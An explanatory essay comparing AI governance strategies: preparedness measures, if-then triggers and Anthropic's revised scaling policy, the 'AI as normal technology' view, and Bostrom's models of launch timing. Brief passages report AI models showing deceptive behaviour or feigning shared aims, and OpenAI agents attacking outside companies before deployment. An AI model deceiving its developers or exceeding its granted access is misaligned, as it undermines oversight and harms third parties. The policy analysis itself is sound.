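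They also reject the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any risky activity until its proponents prove it safe, because it ignores the harm a ban can do. Some scholars defend it for extreme cases, arguing that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. This reply works against the argument from infinite losses but is weaker against Amodei's waiting period, whose supporters claim only that a leading company can spare a few weeks to look for faults.

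Their other objection is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Governments also find it hard to change rules once they adopt them.

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock told readers who still wanted strict rules that their measures could pass and a ban couldn't. A treaty banning frontier development still looks remote, but a compulsory limit on its speed has looked less remote since the heads of several leading companies backed pacing in September.

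### What governments would build

The list begins with measures to give the government more information. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Winter and Bullock would add confidential reports to a federal agency, covering details that companies can't safely publish. Independent auditors would later check these reports. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring such reports, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

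Employees who report dangers would also get more protection. California's law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill protecting anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. This matters because a company could probably have released, legally and without warning, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Such a release might have done great damage.

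Proponents of building the power to act now want governments to test AI models themselves and pay independent testers to do so. This takes expert staff, and hiring is their highest priority. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they think even Britain spends far too little. Governments can't match the salaries at AI companies, so proponents suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also want governments to set security standards that protect model weights from theft, and to make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

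Finally, they want rules that officials can update. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying one of the world's best. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another to change the definition, while an agency could have changed it quickly. The same problem affects the threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation, which today's frontier models exceed a hundredfold. However, voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

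For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state AI laws before federal ones exist. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't repeal a broad ban on state AI laws or pass federal laws to replace the state ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill.

### Spending almost without limit

The strategy is "radical" because its proponents would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) quotes a version that says "extraordinary amount" instead. The proponents argue that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

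A $100 million measure with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. It repays its cost a thousand times if success is worth $2 trillion, a little under 2% of the world's yearly output. If AI puts $1,000 trillion at stake, or eight to nine years of world output, success would have to improve the outcome by one part in 500 to be worth that much. That is possible for a good testing agency. But if success improved the outcome by only one part in a million, the measure would be worth $50 million on average, half its cost. Some positive impact is therefore not enough, and someone has to estimate how large the impact would be.

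The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, advises regulators to avoid "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone into handing over a wallet by promising a fantastic reward that will almost certainly never come. A 5% chance is much higher than the chance of that reward. The argument's more serious weakness is that high stakes multiply harm as well as benefit. If a measure has a 5% chance of doing good and a 6% chance of doing equal harm, it is a bad idea however little it costs. Winter and Bullock restrict their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so their argument depends on judging that correctly, which the importance of AI doesn't make easier.

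The argument for spending money almost without limit doesn't extend to political capital. A Congress that passes 27 laws in a year has limited attention, and a bill on AI reporting may displace a better one. The calculation does support a large increase in CAISI's budget, which would have to grow tenfold just to match that of Britain's institute.

### Measures that help on any timeline

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already described a cautious version of this approach in the March 2025 newsletter *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that he had so far backed only "no regret" actions, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He listed independent testing of models, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at frontier companies.

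Testing and monitoring fit the description well. Chip factories and power stations fit it less well, because their owners may regret them if demand disappoints, and people who want to slow AI down would regret the extra computing power if demand is strong. Clark's employer also needs both the factories and the power stations. A measure fits the description only if it holds up across different views of the danger as well as different timelines.

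Clark wrote that these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. But stronger measures would be damaging mistakes if he was wrong about the date. Extreme security would make life miserable for a company's staff and slow its work, and the company might later abandon the precautions. Compulsory testing before release would add friction and provoke a backlash, as SB 1047 had. Publicising a specific misuse could persuade politicians, but they would be harder to persuade next time if the harm never came, and the publicity might inspire someone to try it.

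By May 2026, Clark thought there was a better than 60% chance that AI would be able to do AI research and development entirely by itself by the end of 2028 (X-Risk Daily, *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D*, 2026). That same month, he endorsed all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations.

In June his chief executive, Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that measures to "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, had seemed to be all that was possible but were "not enough". He thought Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had shown that the risks were real. He now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Anthropic was thus proposing compulsory testing, which Clark had listed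 fifteen months earlier among the measures he might regret.

Amodei made this change on his own judgement, though it can look like the strategy working as intended, with light rules first and binding ones once the danger was clear. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough when transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they don't name any sign by which a government could recognise that moment.

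### How a trigger works

A trigger is an observable sign that sets off a particular measure, with both agreed in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea for AI in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model's release or development if they aren't ready.

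His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise malicious people so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't meet both conditions, it must not release the model or even keep it.

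Nobody can observe that capability directly, because doing so would require novices to build real weapons. Researchers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out where novices most need help. More often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that does well may or may not have it. The developer should therefore act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near, and the faster models improve, the earlier it must act. Testers can also miss an ability by prompting the model badly, or overestimate a model that has memorised similar questions.

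Someone must then check the safeguards. Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that would try to defeat them and approve them only if it failed. The team could come from outside the company, for example from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Triggers are useful because people who disagree about timelines can agree on them. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the safeguards to take effect next year, while someone who expects such models in several decades will expect to pay for little more than the tests until then.

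### How the developers' frameworks have changed

By 2024 three leading developers had published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical in four areas of risk. It would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards at higher "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each required. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example and report that laws in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks.

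In April 2025 OpenAI cut its four grades to two, high and critical. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already had a similar escape clause in a footnote.

Anthropic's larger change came on 24 February 2026, with the third version of its policy. Karnofsky led the rewriting.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
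|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic promised to pause development and release | Anthropic makes no such promise, but says it remains free to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop hostile states stealing a model | Anthropic's own commitment at a future level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | AI that doubles the overall rate of AI progress |
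| Public reporting on risk | Mainly documents on individual models | Also a report every three to six months on overall risk, covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it changed its policy. It gave two main reasons for the change. If it paused while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

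The second reason reflects a general weakness of voluntary triggers, which is that the company judging whether a trigger has been met also bears the burden of responding. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, and in November it said it had met the new one. This doesn't prove bad faith, and Anthropic published its doubts, but it shows how hard it is for a company to keep to a threshold it set for itself.

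An independent judge could remove the incentive while keeping the response. The new policy required outside review of a risk report only if the model was highly capable and Anthropic had cut substantial parts from the published version. In April Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of the company's board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

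Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but came to think better of it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger thezvi is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right, since people who joined or trusted the company because of the old promise gained nothing from the new honesty.

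### Whether anyone would use the option

In the earlier release example, waiting a year was worth 63, against 10 for releasing at once, because the company would abandon a model that proved harmful. If it would abandon a harmful model only half the time, waiting is worth 33. If it would release the model anyway, waiting is worth 3, less than releasing at once.

Critics of triggers think this last case is close to the truth. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done so, or nearly so, and the companies have not paused. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* argues that a similar proposal from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others means racing to the brink and hoping to stop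 there.

Warning signs are easy to pick after they have appeared, and researchers may have learned since 2020 that some were less alarming than they seemed. Still, Anthropic's record supports part of the criticism. Its triggers led it to build the expensive safeguards in its policy, which it switched on as a precaution. But it withdrew the promise that would have made it fall behind its rivals. A trigger that requires a company to stop probably has to bind its rivals too, and the capability thresholds in Amodei's November proposal are an if-then commitment of that kind.

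Some dangers may never set off a trigger. A reader commenting on Bullock's article in AI Frontiers described automated decisions that each do a little harm, such as a job application ranked too low or a loan priced slightly too high. Nobody sues over any one of them, and the accumulated harm becomes normal. Better information would help a government notice this harm, but a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not.

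### New powers in the wrong hands

Libertarians worry that a regulator with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting, testing and hiring give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Their proposal deliberately leaves out wider emergency powers. They think the government punished Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime, although a real emergency might call for the same powers. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

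Clark agrees with their proposals but doubts this reassurance, because a determined government can often make a power far more forceful than its drafters imagined. In an earlier passage, which *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes, he called policy a ratchet because governments are reluctant to give power back. These are reasons to choose carefully among the measures. An agency that can only test models and publish the results is hard to misuse, but one that can also redefine which companies its rules cover, without public consultation, is easier to turn against a company the president dislikes.

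### Whether the strategy mainly suits the industry

Winter and Bullock promise that their measures will cost companies almost nothing, and companies have welcomed several of them. OpenAI has proposed expanding CAISI's role, and some leading developers have asked for compulsory audits. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that the industry likes this strategy because it postpones companies' costs while the public bears the risk.

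Bullock (2026) accepts that companies would benefit, because if the public suddenly demanded regulation they would rather face a competent regulator than a panicked one. That explains their support but doesn't refute the suspicion. The test is whether companies keep backing the approach when a trigger would hurt their interests. Winter and Bullock say that everyone claims to want more testing, yet Congress has treated bills to require it as gestures. Amodei has since asked for stricter rules than Winter and Bullock did, but Bullock has pointed out that the bill Anthropic promoted was much weaker than Amodei's essays.

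## The case for waiting for evidence and strengthening society's defences

Triggers and waiting periods apply to the companies that build AI. A third group thinks governments should pay more attention to how people use it, because they believe that most harm arises in use and that use spreads slowly enough for society to notice problems and respond. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

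In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, over decades. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI with methods that largely exist already, without drastic laws or a breakthrough in alignment.

### Why use lags behind capability

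Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces better methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the later stages. The two researchers listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because complex models are harder to test. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its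 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had been detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

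A third limit is how fast AI can learn from practice in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took over two decades because the practice had to be safe on real roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI might have to learn it separately in each workplace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether AGI can be developed "in an ivory tower", without this kind of learning. If it can, this limit mostly disappears, and only the slowness of customers and institutions remains.

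Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point and lists obstacles that would remain, including court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems.

### Choosing a policy when the experts won't agree

Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask governments to rely entirely on this forecast. They expect experts to keep disagreeing, and they doubt that compromise will help, because some measures are useful in one future and harmful in another. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it mainly makes those companies more powerful.

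They also reject expected-value calculations for this purpose. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has similar past cases or an exact model for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor say catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out.

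This is why they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to:

- fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, about which they think strikingly little is known;
- monitor AI's uses and failures, by law if necessary;
- tell researchers what kind of evidence would affect a decision;
- consider, for every AI policy, whether it would make evidence easier or harder to collect.

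The comparison with the asteroid YR4 is only partly reassuring. Astronomers had seven years and could measure the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas some of the evidence about advanced AI will come from building it.

Until the evidence arrives, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies by two rules. A policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. And a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These rules have the advantage that they can be applied without estimating probabilities, but they aren't neutral. Any measure strong enough to stop an uncontrollable AI will do some harm if no such AI is coming, so the first rule excludes it however likely the danger is.

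### Resilience instead of restriction

The measures that pass both rules mostly build resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb a shock, limit the damage and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative nonproliferation, meaning any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models.

The argument for resilience starts from the fact that a model may not know a user's intentions. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or may be phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords. The request looks the same in both cases, so a model can't refuse thieves without also refusing honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against both human and AI attackers. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI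 designed them.

They also think the consequences are severe when restriction fails. If many services depend on a few permitted models, one flaw affects them all, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) spread in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be unprepared if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

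Better defences change the earlier calculation about release. If a year's wait were certain to reveal the harm, defences would have to cut the damage from 200 to about 23 to make immediate release as good as waiting. If the wait had only a one in four chance of revealing the harm, cutting the damage to about 93 would be enough. The case for resilience is therefore much stronger if people learn little about a model before they use it.

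Institutions that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to adopt defences against it. A hospital that takes ten years to change its working methods won't secure its computers in six months. In his June essay, Amodei complains more generally that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the US government's record on it underwhelming. Even on measures that all sides support, such as transparency and audits, they had seen no concrete federal action. They argue that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good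 advice if AI improves slowly but hard to follow if it improves quickly.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes to similar conclusions from a different starting point, permissionless innovation, which is the idea that people should be able to create things without anyone's prior approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, "mother, may I". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* explains his position that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

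The history of encryption supports this rule. The US government once feared that encryption software would help criminals, so it restricted exports, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. A licensing requirement for AI would also bind only people within the government's jurisdiction. Thierer (2025) told Congress that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up with America in AI.

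Thierer's rule leaves open what counts as a concrete, near-term threat. The law scholar Kevin Frazier offers one answer in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026). He would allow permissionless innovation for "Boring AI", the great majority of applications, and reserve intervention for proven risks at the frontier. He wants AI laws to have sunset clauses, so that they expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund research on whether the laws work. As a warning, he cites bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and they might teach people to ignore more important ones.

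Frazier agreed with much of what Amodei wrote in January. By August Amodei was asking for much more, and David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that libertarians tend to see all regulation as a brake while other people see it as a check on corporate power, and that which view is right depends on what a rule contains (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

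Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Amodei on that general point than to Thierer. They support rules for particular industries and think rules can speed up adoption. For example, registrations of small drones rose rapidly after American regulators set clear rules for them in 2016. They also say that regulators, such as the agency that approves medical devices, are part of the reason AI spreads slowly enough to give society time to react. A government that abolished those rules because AI spreads slowly would remove one cause of the slow spread. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell says that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

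### What they kept and changed in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their view of the dangers (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In reply, they separated two arguments that readers had often merged. Their forecast for jobs depends on slow adoption, while their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption doesn't protect against hackers, because they don't have to wait for an organisation to change.

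Kapoor and Narayanan remained fairly optimistic about defenders. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access than attackers to the systems being tested. But Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that the AI transition would not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They described voluntary tests before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time, and said that limiting access might help in the short run. They still opposed licences and bans on open-weight models, since they thought public models were at most a few months behind the frontier.

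Amodei's supporters also measure the gains from his waiting period in months, so part of this dispute is about how much a few months matter. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before harm appears, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's November outline clearly meets the first criterion but not the third, because it is a proposed statute. Whether it meets the second depends on the danger, since a developer is only indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model but plainly responsible when it loses control of its own system.

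In July their position on recursive self-improvement changed too. A 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, had said that focusing on deployment was right even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this, because no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

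Their team's own research supports some of that calm. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The study covers only two cases and used models from before the autumn releases. It also tests whether AI can replace researchers, but a company can speed up a great deal while people still choose the questions. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, a rough doubling in speed caused mostly by AI, describes that situation.

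The break-in by OpenAI's agents this summer is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The guide says that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed, but these agents attacked outside companies before they were deployed to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the remedy is ordinary security engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs. But the developer has to apply that remedy internally, and their approach focuses mostly elsewhere.

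### What the 2026 figures show about uptake

Software is the best place to test the theory, because AI is most capable there and few regulations restrict its use. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes adoption in this field as exceptionally rapid, but what happens after adoption is slow.

A study of 100,000 developers found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. The two researchers explain the gap by comparing the work to a "sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then check it and take responsibility for it. They say AI has sped up only the middle step. The arithmetic fits their explanation. If engineers once spent 26% of their time writing code, making that step eight times as fast would raise output by 30%, and making it instantaneous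 would raise output by only 36%. Earlier studies put the share of time spent writing code at between 9% and 61%.

By the same arithmetic, much depends on the other layers: if AI also halved the time engineers spend deciding and checking, output would be about 2.5 times the original level. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing that work, because they must answer for what they deliver and can insist on doing it through law and professional norms. That depends partly on competing firms, which might hand more of the work to AI as it becomes more reliable. At present, firms have reasons for caution. In one dataset of open-source projects, developers' saved versions kept only 44% of the code written by agents.

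The evidence on jobs points the same way, with one important exception.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Mass layoff notices in New York State, which has asked about AI since March 2025 | By late May 2026 one company had cited AI, for 46 of about 25,000 workers |
| Survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide | 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% because of AI they had actually introduced |
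| Employment of US software engineers, in a study by Federal Reserve economists | Still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI |

The layoff notices are weak evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, because firms adjust mainly by hiring fewer people. The last row measures that effect. A shortfall of three points a year for three years leaves roughly 8% fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been, although some of the missing engineers may be working for themselves.

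These figures contradict the claim that capable AI quickly produces mass layoffs. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI's effects will take "decades", since coding agents have been in wide use for only about a year. They also don't measure how much AI is speeding up research inside the few companies that build it.

### Which recommendations need uptake to be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience measures by whether each would help however AI develops. Most would, and people who hold the other views already support many of them.

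| Recommendation | Who else would accept it | Does it depend on slow uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government | Winter and Bullock propose much the same, and Amodei wants at least as much | No |
| Stronger defences for hospitals, power grids and software, and screening of DNA orders | Almost everyone, though people who want to slow AI down think it is far from enough | It is useful either way, but may not be ready in a fast case |
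| Help for firms and public services to adopt AI | People who think delay does the most harm, and many others where the AI is ordinary | Partly, since fast uptake would need less help |
| Open-weight models and several competing regulators | Few people who fear losing control of AI | Less on uptake than on defenders keeping up and AI staying controllable |
| No licences or speed limits for frontier developers | Thierer, and Frazier until a risk is proven | Yes, because harm has to appear early and stay small enough to correct |

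Some critics reject the premise that AI is a normal technology but support the policy anyway. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI's early effects can be gradual even if it is not a normal technology. The post says the policy conclusions may still be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor call only for cautious steps on open models and competing regulators, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI's path changes. Like Winter and Bullock, they don't say what sign should prompt the change. They most want to track how quickly people adopt AI for important tasks, but that would reveal little about a sudden jump in AI progress that began inside a laboratory. To detect one, outsiders would need to see how fast the companies' own research was going, as METR did at Anthropic.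 People who want evidence before restrictions therefore have good reason to support Amodei's embedded evaluators, even if they oppose his speed limit.

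## The case that delay does the irreversible harm

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a speed limit on AI because they expect society to have time to adapt. Other opponents think a delay could do permanent harm. Some worry about the old and the ill, who will die before AI can help to cure them if its development slows down. Others fear that their country will never regain its lead in AI if it gives it up. In the earlier release example, waiting a year reduced the benefit by a tenth, and the company could still release its model afterwards. These opponents answer that nobody can later make up the loss to people who have died, or perhaps to a country that has fallen behind for good.

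### Launching now or never

Bostrom, a philosopher who had spent much of his career warning about human extinction, gave the fullest version of the argument that people will die because of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

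Bostrom's simplest test compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If people survive the launch, he assumes their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%.

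In general, the risk x is acceptable if x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) after a successful one. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

Like the first calculation in the release example, this test leaves out the option of launching later. A patient who would accept surgery today might still be better off waiting for a more skilled surgeon.

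### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds safety research, which reduces the risk of catastrophe the longer people wait. In each year of waiting, a share m of the population dies who would have benefited from a successful launch, while the remaining risk p falls at a rate k. The yearly loss from waiting is m(1 − p) and the yearly gain is kp. These are equal when p = m/(m + k), which is the risk at which to launch if one ignores the years that people live before the launch.

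With m at 2.5% and k at 25%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 9%. That takes about seven years from a starting risk of 50% and about three years from 20%. About 16% of people would die during the seven years, but waiting would still raise the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to 77%. With a starting risk of 20%, the three-year wait would raise that chance only from 80% to 84%.

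An argument that starts from the harm of delay can therefore support delaying for several years. In this model, a year's delay loses only 2.5% of the benefit when averaged over everyone alive, compared with the 10% assumed in the release example, though people who die during that year lose all of it.

The longest waits make sense when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research reduces it very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research hardly reduces it, people die during the wait with little gain in safety. When safety research achieves nothing, Bostrom's basic model recommends launching immediately even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, because everyone now alive would otherwise die anyway.

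The table applies Bostrom's formula to other assumptions. Every row except the last counts the years people live before the launch. Counting those years hardly changes the first result.

| Assumption | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate 2.5% a year, risk falling at 25% a year | 9% | 7 years | 3 years |
| The same, but risk falling at only 5% a year | 32% | 9 years | None |
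| Death rate 0.75% a year | 3% | 12 years | 8 years |
| Life expectancy after the launch of only 60 years | 3% | 11 years | 8 years |
| Other medical progress cuts the death rate by 90%, to 0.25% a year | 0.7% | 17 years | 13 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year | 0.4% | 19 years | 16 years |

The third row corrects a simplification that favours speed. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it overstates early deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. That rate would rise as people now alive aged, so the best wait when the starting risk is 50% is probably between seven and twelve years. The waits at the bottom of the table are less reliable, because safety research is unlikely to keep reducing the risk by the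 same proportion for nearly two decades.

Bostrom's own variations change the result less. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait in his basic model is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, and also assuming that life after the launch will be twice as good shortens it to 6.7. Adding some aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years, when a launch would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

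### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the system that someone might launch. They could then test that system under controlled conditions and use it in their research, whereas today they can study only its weaker forerunners. In one version of his model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months after such a system exists, at 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

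In many versions of the model, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, with safety research reducing the risk by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, and pause for about 1.3 years before launching it.

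He would not fix the length of the pause in advance. In another model, the developer tests the system repeatedly, launching it early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. As with triggers, this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

The plan also depends on being able to stop at the end, when the system would be at its most valuable and competitors would be close behind. Bostrom writes that no company currently leads by more than a few months, which is much less than 1.3 years. Racing to build the system without being able to stop at the end would bring the dangers of speed without the benefits of the pause. His model is therefore a reason to start early on building the means to pause, even for people who don't want to use them yet.

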